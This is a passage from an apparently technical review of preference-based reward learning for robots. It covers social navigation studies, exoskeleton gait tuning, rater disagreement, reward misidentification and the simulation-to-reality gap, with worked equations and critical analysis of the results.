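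Wang and colleagues' robot learned everything from people, including how to avoid crashing. In *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023) start from an engineer's reward and ask people only where their answers matter most. This is a better use of people's time, since engineers already know that a robot shouldn't hit walls. The method looks for Pareto optimal policies, which cannot do better on one objective without doing worse on another. They used answers from a user study to train a policy for social navigation. De Heuvel and colleagues also kept a written task reward in their interface study, and their robots moved more smoothly after training on people's answers.

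### Yes-or-no answers about a camera view

*HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) used human feedback on single camera images instead of pairs of runs. Most of the images came from recordings of people steering robots around a university campus. The researchers added about 33,000 frames of their own, mostly from runs cut short before something went wrong. For each image, an annotator said whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or driving badly.

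Software then ranks 25 possible actions, which combine five speeds with five turning rates. The operator's actual action normally comes first, followed by the others in order of closeness to it, but the annotator's answers can change the order. For example, if the robot could turn left but not right, a gentle left turn ranks above an equally gentle right turn. If the annotator reported danger, a slower action with a sharp turn usually replaces the operator's at the top. The researchers fitted the reward model using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings.

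*HALO* is closer to imitation with human corrections than to a measure of comfort. A ranking of 25 actions implies 300 pairwise comparisons, but the annotators' five yes-or-no answers carry at most five bits, so most of the ranking comes from the operator's driving and the closeness rule. The annotators also said what the robot could do, rather than what the people in the picture would like it to do.

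The researchers tested it on a Husky, a four-wheeled outdoor robot, with ten runs per method in each scene. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without a collision. The methods in the first two columns of results use the same learning algorithm, and those in the last two use a conventional planner.

| Scene | Hand-written reward | *HALO* reward | Planner with lidar | Planner with *HALO* reward |
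|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor crossing | 50% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Pavement in low light | 10% | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| Corridor with glass walls | 0% | 80% | 0% | 40% |

The policy trained with the *HALO* reward clearly did better than the one trained with the hand-written reward. But the hand-written reward relied on lidar to detect obstacles, which often misses glass, while *HALO* used a camera. The corridor result may therefore be due more to the sensor than to the annotators' answers. In the other two scenes, the ordinary planner did at least as well as the learned policy, and adding the *HALO* reward to the planner made it worse.

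The learned reward replaces only part of the formula, and the terms for reaching the goal are still hand-written. Seneviratne and colleagues describe the resulting paths as socially compliant, and the policy's path at the crossing stayed fairly close to a human operator's. However, the study includes no ratings from the pedestrians. They also report that the robot sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of view, which is a good reason to keep a separate stopping rule.

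### Requests in plain language

People can also tell a robot what they want and when they want it. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) use one model to describe the scene from a camera image, including the room type, the lighting and whether anyone is there. A language model turns a person's request into a written rule with conditions, which the person can read and edit. Another converts the rules and the scene description into four weights between 0 and 1, for short routes, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed. These weights adjust a policy based on the one in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptable Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*.

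In one study, 24 people looked at pictures of indoor scenes, made requests, and rated how two language models had interpreted those requests. The better model averaged 6.35 out of 7 for the interpretability of its rules. This is good evidence that a language model can turn a request into a rule that people understand, but the participants never saw a robot act on the rules.

In separate trials, the researchers chose the requests themselves and ran a Toyota service robot five times per condition in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket. A request to keep away from people increased the robot's average distance from them in all three settings, for example from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in the kitchen.

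Asking the robot for efficiency worked less well than Sethuraman and colleagues suggest. In the kitchen, the request shortened the average route from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but the average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 m/s. Dividing distance by speed gives a trip of about 33 seconds instead of 14. They count this as a success because they define efficiency by path length, but someone who had asked for an efficient trip would probably disagree.

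The system is also slow to respond to changes. Describing a new scene and computing the weights takes about 13 seconds on average. At its usual speed in the office, the robot covers 3 metres in that time, slightly more than the whole route. Until the new weights are ready, it steers with the old ones. This delay is acceptable for a rule about kitchens, but too long when somebody steps out of a doorway.

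Here the preferences come from a person, but they can only change the weights on the four objectives that the engineers chose. A request to dim the headlights would have no effect, because none of those objectives covers headlights.

### Preferences from a script

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, replace the rater with a fixed rule. They argue that human labels are expensive and subjective, and that people struggle to give enough accurate answers about complicated scenes. Their rule compares two short clips of a robot in a crowd:

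1. If only one clip contains a collision, the other wins with a label of 0.9, meaning that the reward model should give it a 90 per cent chance of being preferred.
2. Otherwise, the clip with more progress towards the goal wins, with a label of about 0.7.
3. The time that the robot spends dangerously close to people shifts the second label by

$$\alpha = 0.1\tanh\left(\frac{\mu_0 - \mu_1}{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\min}}\right),$$

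where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ measure this exposure in the two clips, and the denominator is its range across the dataset. The fraction can't exceed 1, so the shift is at most 0.076 and the winning label never falls below 0.62. If neither clip contains a collision, one that gets a centimetre further always wins, even if the robot spent all of it too close to somebody and the other robot kept clear.

Hand-written navigation rewards usually include terms for collisions, progress and closeness. *SPLC* uses the same three criteria in a rule for choosing between clips, and closeness, the most social of them, counts least. This rule is itself a hand-written objective, expressed as a preference instead of a reward.

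The new form of reward may still be useful. The researchers trained policies with three learning algorithms and tested each in 500 simulated runs. One of the rival rewards came from human-labelled comparisons. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal.

| Source of the reward | IQL | CQL | TD3BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 93.4% | 36.4% | 82.4% |
| People's comparisons | 93.2% | 82.6% | 62.2% |
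| Script | 94.6% | 95.4% | 90.6% |

Rewards learned from scripted labels worked well with every algorithm, while the hand-written reward failed badly with one. The learned reward gives the policy a signal at every step, which probably makes training easier. This advantage does not come from human judgement, since a script produced the labels.

This comparison is also the closest thing to a check against real people, but it is a poor one. Under IQL, the script's advantage over people's comparisons is seven runs in 500, which could easily be chance. Its advantage under the other two algorithms is large, but the test measures only arrivals, collisions, timeouts and travel time, which are close to the script's own criteria. If the human raters had given up some progress for more clearance, their comparisons would have scored worse on this test. Chen, Fu and colleagues blame the raters' subjectivity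 for the lower scores, but it's impossible to tell from their results whether the answers were biased or reflected something the test didn't measure.

The policy also ran on a TurtleBot 4, which reached its target among five pedestrians without hitting anyone. The paper includes no ratings from the pedestrians.

Scripts are more convincing as a way to test the learning procedure. In *EnQuery*, de Heuvel and colleagues knew the preference they had written into their script, so they could check whether the robot had learned it. Such a test shows that the procedure can recover a known preference, but not whether people hold that preference.

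### A language model as judge of a robot dog

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, to run at a commanded speed over flat ground, waves, stairs and obstacles. A language model, GPT-5-mini, received numerical records of two trajectories and ranked them separately for velocity tracking, stability and smoothness. The reward model outputs a score for each quality, and the researchers add the scores using weights they chose.

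They argue for this method because hand-written rewards for walking are tedious to tune. The expert reward they used for comparison has ten terms, while they used the same plain-language instructions for all four terrains. With 500 pairs of trajectories per reward model, the robot followed speed commands about as well as one trained on the expert reward, and sometimes better.

The language model's labels were more accurate, measured in the paper by agreement with an expert reward, when it judged each quality separately. With one prompt for an overall verdict, its labels matched the expert reward on 63 per cent of 100 pairs. With separate prompts and repeated queries, they matched the corresponding parts of the expert reward on 88 per cent of pairs for velocity, 76 per cent for stability and 98 per cent for smoothness.

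These percentages measure agreement with the formula that the method is meant to replace, and the instructions already resemble that formula closely.

| Quality | What the instructions favour | Similar terms in the expert reward |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | Small differences between actual and commanded velocity | A reward that shrinks as the velocity error grows |
| Stability | Steady height, little vertical movement, slow tilting | Penalties on vertical speed and tilting speed |
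| Smoothness | Small differences between successive commands, few stumbles | A penalty on differences between successive commands |

The 98 per cent shows that a language model can usually tell which list of commands changes less from step to step, not that anyone watching the robot would call the motion smooth. A short program could make the same comparison without errors.

In *MAPL*, the weights for velocity, stability and smoothness are also still set by hand. They are 1.5, 1 and 0.1 on flat ground and waves, and the smoothness weight rises to 0.25 on stairs and obstacles. In the researchers' tests, the exact values mattered little as long as velocity and stability had large weights. Three weights that don't need precise values are much easier to set than ten sensitive ones, so *MAPL* may well save engineers time.

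When the researchers removed smoothness and kept the other two qualities, the robot failed to learn to walk. The reward at each step was the change in the combined score since the previous step, and training went much worse without this. So some of the method's success comes from how it delivers the reward, as with the scripted labels.

Chen, Lin and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one, LAPP, which normally adds a language model's preferences to a hand-written reward. They removed the hand-written reward, and LAPP then failed to learn a useful policy. They consider this the fair comparison, but the result also shows how much LAPP depended on that reward. Another method, DAPPER, gets its labels from a model that processes images, but according to the *MAPL* paper, such labels are expensive and don't capture exact speeds well.

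*MAPL* used no human raters and was not tested on a physical robot. The *Eureka* study was also limited to simulation, but it asked people to compare the finished gaits.

### Whether a language model can stand in for people

A language model might contribute more than a script because it has learned from a great deal of human writing. It could recognize that a robot shouldn't pass between two people who are talking, even if no engineer had thought of that rule. *MAPL* doesn't test this because its instructions to the model already specify what to look for. A better test would instruct the model only to choose the robot people would rather have near them.

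A simple test of whether a language model's preferences match people's would be to show both the same pairs of trajectories, then compare how often the model agrees with a person and how often two people agree with each other. Neither *SPLC* nor *MAPL* reports such a comparison. The 24 people in Sethuraman and colleagues' study judged whether a language model had turned stated wishes into sensible rules, which is easier to check.

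Until someone runs that check for a given robot, scripted and language-model labels are best treated as a convenient way to write an objective. They suit qualities an engineer can measure, such as collisions or how well the robot follows a speed command. Comfort and social acceptability depend on what people think, and labels that don't come from people may not reflect that.

### Motion that the rater can feel

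An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that moves its wearer's legs, so the wearer feels every step. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) introduced the CoSpar method and tested it on the Atalante, an exoskeleton that lets people walk without crutches. Wearers tried gaits from a library computed in advance, and CoSpar built a model from their preferences and found small regions of gaits they liked.

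This becomes difficult when a gait has many adjustable parameters. Six parameters with ten settings each give a million possible gaits. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces LineCoSpar, a method that searches along one line through the space of gaits at a time. A line might contain only ten gaits, and the next line can run in a different direction. LineCoSpar needed few trials in simulations and with human wearers.

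The wearers' preferences corresponded to objective measures of how dynamic a gait was, but differed from person to person. A formula based on those measures might therefore suit a typical wearer but not a particular one. Comparisons are useful here because they can fit the gait to the individual.

In one respect, these results are stronger than most of the navigation results. Wearers judge their own comfort in the physical machine, so the software doesn't have to predict it from how a simulated clip looked to somebody else. But the results are narrower, since choosing among prepared gaits is much easier than learning to walk or to cross a crowd. Each comparison also takes physical effort, and the wearer has to remember how the previous gait felt.

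None of this proves that feeling the motion produces better labels. A direct test would have people judge the same gaits both while wearing the exoskeleton and from video. The navigation studies suggest that direct experience helps. Choi and colleagues' participants struggled to judge speed on a screen, and in Wang and colleagues' trial the people closest to the robot distinguished most clearly between the policies.

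Car passengers also feel the motion, and comfort experiments by de Winkel and colleagues and by Horn and colleagues suggest that they can give useful feedback for a learned driving style. But both groups fixed the motions in advance, so their experiments don't show how well a car would drive after learning from that feedback.

### The experiments side by side

| Study | Task | Source of labels | Compared with | Result | Who rated the motion | Physical robot |
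|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Delivering drinks in a café | 5 people, 100 comparisons | Random settings | Preferred in 27 of 30 simulated pairs and 28 of 30 real ones | The same 5 people, on screen | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Crossing a crowd | 10 people, 1,500 comparisons | Hand-written reward; comparisons alone | More comfortable and natural for people close by | 10 people walking near it | Yes |
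| Seneviratne and colleagues | Outdoor and indoor routes | Annotators' yes-or-no answers, plus operators' driving | Hand-written reward; conventional planner | 80–90% success, against 0–50% for the hand-written reward | No ratings | Yes |
| Sethuraman and colleagues | Indoor routes | Requests in words, chosen by the researchers for the robot runs | Same policy without requests | Kept further from people in all three places | No ratings; 24 people rated the written rules | Yes |
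| Chen, Fu and colleagues | Crossing a crowd | Script | Hand-written reward; people's comparisons | 91–95% success, against 36–93% and 62–93% | No ratings | Demonstration only |
| Chen, Lin and colleagues | Running on four legs | Language model | Expert reward with ten terms | Followed speed commands about as well or better | No ratings | No |
| *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* | Walking in an exoskeleton | Wearers | Other gaits in the library | Found small regions of preferred gaits | The wearers | Yes |
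| Tucker and colleagues | The same, with more parameters | Wearers | Other gaits | Preferences matched measures of how dynamic a gait was, but varied between wearers | The wearers | Yes |

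## Whose comfort a preference measures

The person who chooses an exoskeleton's gait also feels it and has to walk in it. With a corridor robot, a rater may pick one of two clips on a screen, and somebody else meets the robot later, perhaps every working day.

A preference is a choice between two behaviours. Comfort is how a person feels while the robot is near. Acceptance is what the person will tolerate, or want to keep, after weeks of use. The three can differ even for one person. Somebody might choose the clip of the parcel robot weaving past people because it looks clever, but tense up when the robot does this beside them, and hardly notice it a month later. Preference and comfort also differed in Scheunemann and colleagues' experiment with the ball-shaped robot.

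### Five weeks with the same robot

In *Living with Robots* (2007), Koay, Syrdal and colleagues invited 12 university staff and students to a house for eight one-hour sessions over five weeks. In three of the sessions, a robot drove towards each person, who pressed a button when it had come close enough. On average, they pressed it when the robot was 56.5 centimetres away in the first week, 57.0 in the second and 51.4 in the fifth. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

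In the first week, the 33 participants kept human-like robots further away than mechanical-looking ones. By the second week, this difference had shrunk among the 12 who stayed on. A reward model fitted to first-week answers might therefore include a distinction that people soon stop making. However, a real difference is also harder to detect with 12 people than with 33.

The study also shows that people may let a robot come close without being comfortable with it. Sometimes the robot brought a tray of cups for the person to search through, and sometimes it came to take voice commands. People let it come closer with the tray, to 49.9 centimetres on average against 56.7 for voice commands, probably because they had to reach the tray. In half of the approaches, the button only recorded the distance and did not stop the robot. When asked about these approaches in the fifth week, seven people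 called the voice-command visit the most comfortable and one chose the tray. Where the button did stop the robot, opinion was about evenly split.

Over longer periods, users' opinions of a robot can both fall and rise. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016), in *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, placed 70 robots in homes for up to six months and questioned the users six times. Users' evaluations fell at first and rose later. De Graaf and colleagues connect the rise with the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. An average rating can also rise because unhappy users drop out of a study.

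Comparisons collected in one afternoon measure first impressions, so it would make sense to ask the owner of a home robot again after a month or two.

There is still little evidence on how motion affects comfort over time. Howell, Kolb and colleagues (2023) began studying this in first-time users because earlier research had mostly measured preferences without following how people get used to a robot. The term "long-term" can also mislead. *Developing autonomous behaviors for a consumer robot to hang out near people*, which describes a robot that ran in homes for weeks, cites a definition that requires only five sessions of any length, which could all take place in one afternoon.

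### From choices to comfort

The case for learning comfort from comparisons assumes that raters notice what makes a robot unpleasant to be near, that the reward model learns the reason for their choices, and that the raters want what the people around the robot want. If all three assumptions hold, a robot whose policy is trained well on the learned reward should be comfortable to be near. Any of them can fail while the reward model still accurately predicts new answers from the same raters.

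In *Exploring Human Preferences for Adapting Inappropriate Robot Navigation Behaviors*, Zhou, Vroon and Kortuem (2024) had 12 people walk through an indoor crossing six times while an operator steered a small wheeled robot around them. Participants pressed a button whenever the robot behaved inappropriately, then watched the recordings and explained each press. Of the 139 cases, 59 were about blocking and 48 about acceleration. Only five were about the robot coming too close, although most hand-written comfort terms are based on distance. The researchers suggest that people tolerated closeness because the paths were only 0.8 to 1.2 metres wide.

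In 96 cases, participants also described the robot as adapting after they pressed the button, but the button sent no signal to the operator. The robot may well have slowed down or turned at that moment, but not in response to them.

Participants varied widely in what they noticed. One reported two problems and others reported 18. One complained only about acceleration, while blocking somebody's path made up more than 65 per cent of the complaints from each of two others. If the person who complained only about acceleration had rated all the clips, the reward model might never have learned that blocking matters.

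### Right answers for the wrong reason

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether a reward model that predicts answers well also trains a robot well. The three simulated tasks were reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. A script with a known reward function answered 52,326 comparisons for each task. The reward model had access to everything the script's answers depended on.

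| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the worse policy scored higher than the better one under the learned reward (for example, 45.0 against 3.4 for reaching), so the learning algorithm did not cause the failure.

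In the feeding task, for example, the true reward favours a small distance $|x|$ between the spoon and the mouth, where $x$ is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. In most of the recordings the spoon approached from the front, where $x$ and $|x|$ are equal, and the reward model learned to favour a lower $x$. It therefore scored a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth, where $x$ is −10, above one at the mouth, where $x$ is 0. The trained arm moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

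Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification. The learned reward predicts new comparisons well but leads to bad behaviour when a policy is trained to maximise it. The large number of comparisons may have protected against this less than it seems, because 52,326 is exactly the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form. If the comparisons came from pairing those trajectories, most of them showed the same few hundred runs in new combinations.

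Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. The reaching arm learned to spin because high joint speeds happened to go with slightly higher rewards in the data. Errors in the answers lowered success but left the reward model's accuracy high, and larger reward models didn't reliably help. In one test, hiding the inputs that showed whether food was still on the spoon cut feeding success from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent, because the arm reached the mouth but spilled the food.

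The same could happen in a corridor. Suppose that in every pair of clips, the slower robot also leaves more room when it passes someone. Raters choose it because it is slow, but the reward model may learn to reward the extra room. The trained robot could then leave more room but pass at full speed.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates the problem to a video game in which the coin is always on the right. A learner can confuse running to the right with getting the coin, and nothing in its training data reveals the mistake.

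One remedy is to keep asking raters for comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did. Raters would then see the spinning arm and reject it. Tien and colleagues agree that this may help somewhat, though it works best for faults that are easy to see. They also tried penalising the policy for straying from the behaviour shown in the comparisons, but this made performance worse.

Another remedy is to ask people for their reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested this with a simulated arm that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. During training the larger cube was always red. Their software converts a trajectory into a list of numbers $\phi$ and the reason, "the cube is larger", into a list $\psi$. It then splits the trajectory's list into two parts:

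$$\phi = \phi_\parallel + \phi_\perp, \qquad \phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi.$$

The part $\phi_\parallel$ lies along the reason, and training makes this part account for the choice. Everything else, ideally including the colour, goes into $\phi_\perp$. The stricter version of the method pushes $\phi_\perp$ to add the same amount to both trajectories' scores.

The researchers then swapped the colours. An ordinary reward model trained on picking and placing predicted 60 per cent of the picking comparisons correctly, and the stricter version with reasons predicted 82 per cent. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, the stricter version still predicted 78 per cent correctly. But on a pulling task, the ordinary model did slightly better.

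Hwang and colleagues also used simulation and scripted answers, and every comparison in the cube test had the same correct reason. People would need more time to answer, and they can be wrong about their own reasons. For example, someone startled by a robot's acceleration may say it came too close.

### Half want left and half want right

A reward model can also fail when every rater answers consistently but the raters disagree. Suppose the parcel robot meets somebody in the middle of a wide corridor. Let $y$ be its sideways offset as it passes, −1 metre on the left and +1 on the right, and let the learned reward be $r = wy$. Half of the raters always choose the left and half always choose the right. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average loss is

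$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + e^{-2w}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + e^{2w}\right),$$

which is lowest at $w = 0$. The learned reward is then zero for every path, as if nobody had answered. The task reward decides alone, and it favours the shortest path, straight down the middle towards the person. The collision penalty would presumably make the robot stop or swerve at the last moment, which none of the raters wanted.

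A slight majority has little effect. If 55 of 100 raters choose the right, $w$ is only 0.1, which may be too small to outweigh the penalty for a longer path.

Averaging raters' preferences does less harm when a compromise is tolerable. If half of the raters want a gap of 0.6 metres and half want 1.2, a gap of 0.9 metres probably bothers few of them. If they disagree about which side the robot should pass on, the midpoint is worse for everybody than either side.

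A richer reward model could include a squared term, $r = w_1 y + w_2 y^2$. But if raters only compare left with right, the squared term is the same for both paths and cancels, so their answers can't determine $w_2$. They also need to compare each side with the middle. If they reject the middle nine times out of ten, $w_2$ is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, and both sides get a higher reward than the middle.

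| Remedy | Result in the corridor | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Richer reward model | The robot passes on one side or the other | More varied comparisons, and half of the people still get the side they dislike |
| One reward per group | Each group can have its preferred side | Fewer answers per reward, and the robot must know which group the person ahead belongs to |
| Personalisation | The owner gets their preferred side | Questions for every owner, and everyone else gets the owner's side |

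For this disagreement, a written rule is probably better than any of these. Surveys cited in *SoGuDiff* (2026) list passing on a consistent side among the conventions that affect comfort, and *From Learning to Relearning* (2021) lists passing on the right among the norms for robots. If a robot always keeps to the same side, people know where it will go, and that probably matters more than which side it uses.

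Disagreement is harder to spot when different people rate different situations. Suppose nurses rate all the clips from hospital wards, visitors rate all the clips from lobbies, and nurses prefer faster robots. A reward model trained on these ratings may favor speed on wards, though patients might disagree. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), which is about reward models for text, identifies this kind of confounding by users' own objectives as a way simple models can fail.

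Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues filtered raters for agreement with the average. Such filtering can also hide disagreement by removing a minority with a consistent view.

### People missing from the ratings

Researchers often use raters who are easy to recruit, such as the robotics students and professionals in Wang and colleagues' study. Zhou's participants had design experience and an average age of 29, and Koay's 12 participants were between 21 and 40. Wheelchair users, children and older people are seldom raters, though they share the same corridors. SocNavData2026 records each rater's age, gender and country, so other researchers can compare those groups, but its specification has no field for wheelchair use.

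A distance chosen by one group may not suit another. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) note in *Walking with Robots* that the preferred distance can vary with the situation, culture and personality. In a narrow passage, it may be acceptable to come close on one side of a person but not on the other.

Brown and colleagues filmed cleaning robots in a large European airport for six hours. They found that the robots disrupted people's movement partly because the robots didn't recognise who was together. Pedestrians avoid walking through groups, and they can see that a parent and child are together even when the two are some way apart. Raters who see people only from above, as in SocNavData2026, may miss such a relationship.

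Bystanders also do work for robots. Brown and colleagues review studies in which people cleared space for delivery robots, adapted to their movement and, in Tallinn, freed them from snow. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) argues for studying robots throughout their deployment. Doing so would show how much of this work people do, which a short clip can't show.

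Including a few people from each group doesn't solve the problem if the software pools all the answers. Suppose a robot can wait in the corridor, where it leaves a 60-centimetre gap, or in a side bay, which takes five seconds longer. Of 100 raters, 98 prefer the corridor. The other two prefer the bay because they use wheelchairs and can't get through the gap. The fitted reward favours the corridor by $\ln(98/2)$, or about 3.9. Recruiting 1,000 raters in the same proportions would give the same result.

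Pooled comparisons reflect how many people object, but not how much the outcome matters to each of them. Engineers could give the two wheelchair users' answers more weight, but a fixed rule about clear width is safer because getting through a corridor is a need rather than a preference.

Some systems adapt to the person instead. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2023) describes one with separate norms for children, adults and older people. Such a robot has to guess each person's age, and if it guesses wrong, it may follow the wrong norms. Using one cautious default for everybody would remove the need to guess, but it would make trips slower.

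### The owner and everybody else

The case for personalisation is strongest for a robot in its owner's home. The owner lives with it for years, can correct it often, and may have needs that average preferences don't reflect. Someone with limited reach, for example, may want a robot to come much closer than most people would like. Owners also get used to their robots, so a setting chosen for strangers could become more cautious than necessary.

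The case for fairness to others is strongest when the same robot is in a shared corridor. The neighbours didn't choose it and can't change its settings, and they may meet it every day. A distance that feels normal to the owner after a month may still alarm a visitor. If every robot in a building follows its own owner's style, people can't learn what to expect from robots in general.

The best solution is probably to make the owner's control depend on where the robot is. At home, the owner could choose almost anything that is physically safe. In shared spaces, the robot would keep the largest of three distances: the one it needs to stop, the one the owner wants, and a minimum set for everybody. In the corridor, the owner could then ask for more caution, and accept slower deliveries, but could not ask for less.

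Existing designs could accommodate such a rule. Sethuraman and colleagues store a user's requests separately from two baseline objectives (reaching the goal and avoiding collisions) that no request may override. Engineers could add protections for bystanders to these objectives. Someone would still have to choose those protections, and the owner shouldn't be the only person consulted.

### What people want when a robot gets it wrong

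Even a well-trained robot will sometimes annoy people, so what it does next also matters. Zhou and colleagues asked participants how they would have liked each of the 139 incidents to change. Every time, participants wanted the robot to change its behaviour rather than to change their own. The reported p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-42}$ treats the answers as independent, although they came from only 12 people. Counting each person once gives about 0.0005, which is still strong evidence. But the participants had just pressed a button to report the robot's misbehaviour, so they would naturally expect the robot to fix it.

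The most common requests were for the robot to move away (60) or stop (37). The right response also depended on the complaint, because people worried about safety tended to want the robot to slow down, while those whose path it had interfered with wanted it to move away.

A week later, the same people watched their recordings again and rated 12 possible responses on a scale that apparently ran from −2 to +2. Moving aside and then stopping scored best, with an average of 1.19, and carrying on as before scored −1.43. The participants had to imagine these responses, so a test with a robot that carries them out could give different results.

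Zhou and colleagues conclude that a robot that has behaved inappropriately should change its own motion and assume that the person will carry on. This fits the complaints in Chicago, where people objected to making way for pavement robots. Zhou and colleagues add that moving aside and stopping may suit narrow spaces better than open ones.

Pulling over can also fail if the space is too narrow. The robot in the experiment was 43 centimetres wide, so pulling over in the 1.2-metre path would leave at most 77 centimetres, enough for a person on foot and for many wheelchairs. In the 0.8-metre path it would leave at most 37 centimetres, and the only considerate response would be to back out.

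## Why simulated motion changes on real hardware

A robot may learn in a simulator to pull aside and stop smoothly, then shudder and overshoot in a real corridor. Its policy is the same, but the real motors, sensors, floor and frame behave differently from the simulated ones. Aljalbout and colleagues call these differences the reality gap. A large reality gap doesn't always cause a large performance gap (the difference in return between simulation and reality), because some policies tolerate slow motors or a slippery floor.

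### The parts of the gap

The two middle columns below follow their survey, and the last gives the likely effect on somebody nearby.

| Part of the gap | In most simulators | On a real robot | What a person would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors and gears | Commanded force arrives at once | Force arrives late, tiny commands have no effect, and gear teeth have some play between them | Jerky starts, knocking sounds |
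| Delay | Messages arrive instantly | Messages arrive late or get lost, and backup software may then slow the robot down | Weaving, overshooting, freezing |
| Sensor noise | Random errors of a fixed size | Errors vary with distance, surface and motion, and one error resembles the last | Trembling at rest, swerving for no visible reason |
| Contact and friction | Bodies touch at points and follow a simple friction formula | Materials deform, and surfaces alternately stick and slip | Squeaks, scraping, a sudden shove when a stuck part comes free |
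| Flexing structure | Rigid frames and joints | Frames bend and vibrate under load | A wobble after stopping, rattling panels, a buzz in anything the robot hands over |

Some of these effects are worst at low speed, which matters for a robot that slows down near people. If its motors don't respond to very small commands, the robot may move jerkily as it passes someone slowly. Protective software can also change the motion if engineers install it only on the physical robot. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, a rule in such software caused the sudden stops that people heard.

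Delay alone can turn a good policy into a bad one. Suppose the parcel robot is 10 degrees off course. At every step, its policy turns it by a fraction $k$ of the error it has measured. If each measurement arrives one step late, the error $e$ follows

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k\,e_{t-1}.$$

With $k = 1$ and no delay, the robot faces the right way after one step of 0.2 seconds. With the delay, it keeps turning after it has reached the right heading, because it is responding to the old error. The error goes from 10 degrees to 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and back to 10, so the robot swings to one side and back every 1.2 seconds and never settles. Somebody walking towards it can't tell which side it will pass on.

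### How a noisy sensor makes an arm tremble

Training often produces a steep policy, one whose commands change a lot when its readings change a little. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues showed this in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using a very simple problem with no noise or complicated physics. The learner is given its distance from a goal and chooses how far to move, so the best move is exactly that distance. The trained policies still acted almost like a switch, pushing hard one way or the other, and their commands oscillated around the goal.

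An example with invented numbers helps show what a steep policy does on hardware. An arm reaches half a metre from its shoulder joint and receives 30 commands a second. A steep policy corrects the whole measured error at each step, while a gentle one corrects a tenth of it. In simulation with a perfect sensor, the steep policy reaches its target angle in one step. The gentle one needs 22 steps, about 0.7 seconds, to remove 90 per cent of the error. Both complete the task, and a reward for speed scores the steep one higher.

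On the real arm, suppose the sensor's error alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 degrees. The following then happens:

1. The joint is on target, but the sensor reports that it is 0.1 degrees too far forward.
2. The steep policy moves it back by 0.1 degrees, so now it really is off target.
3. The sensor's error changes sign and adds to the real one, so the policy sees an error of 0.2 degrees and corrects by that much in the other direction.
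4. The motor reverses 30 times a second. At each reversal the gear teeth cross the play between them and knock together, which people hear as chatter.
5. The hand swings about 0.9 millimetres to either side of its target, 15 times a second.

If the arm followed these commands fully and smoothly, its hand would reach a peak acceleration of almost 8 m/s². A real motor would probably follow them only partly, and much of the remaining effort would become heat and noise. With the gentle policy, the hand would swing by only about 0.05 millimetres. Real sensor noise is less regular than this, so the trembling would also be less regular.

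These differences between simulated and real motion would hardly affect a task score, because a cup that lands a millimetre off is still on the table. But a person taking the cup from the robot's hand would feel it vibrating.

Mysore and colleagues found the same problem with small drones. Neural-network controllers from an earlier project followed a pilot's commands reasonably well in simulation. On the physical drone, their motor commands oscillated so fast that the motors overheated or the drone couldn't fly. Only a handful of the trained controllers were fit to fly.

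### Making the policy itself smoother

Engineers commonly add a penalty on action change to the reward, such as $-\lambda\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2$, where $a_t$ is the command at step $t$. A policy learns from this penalty only indirectly, through the algorithm's estimate of future reward, and that estimate can be poor. Mysore and colleagues instead put the penalty into the procedure that adjusts the network. Their method, CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), maximises

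$$J_{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T L_T - \lambda_S L_S,$$

where $J$ is the usual training objective and the two weights $\lambda$ set the strength of the penalties. Writing $\pi(s)$ for the policy's command in state $s$, the temporal penalty compares commands at successive moments:

$$L_T = \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1}) \rVert.$$

The spatial penalty compares the command in the actual state with the command in a slightly altered copy of it:

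$$L_S = \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar{s}) \rVert, \qquad \bar{s} \sim N(s_t, \sigma).$$

Here $\sigma$ is roughly the sensor error that engineers expect on the real robot. In the arm example, shifting the reading by 0.1 degrees changes the steep policy's correction by 0.1 degrees and the gentle policy's by 0.01, so the steep policy's penalty is ten times as large. The penalty works even if the simulated sensor has no error.

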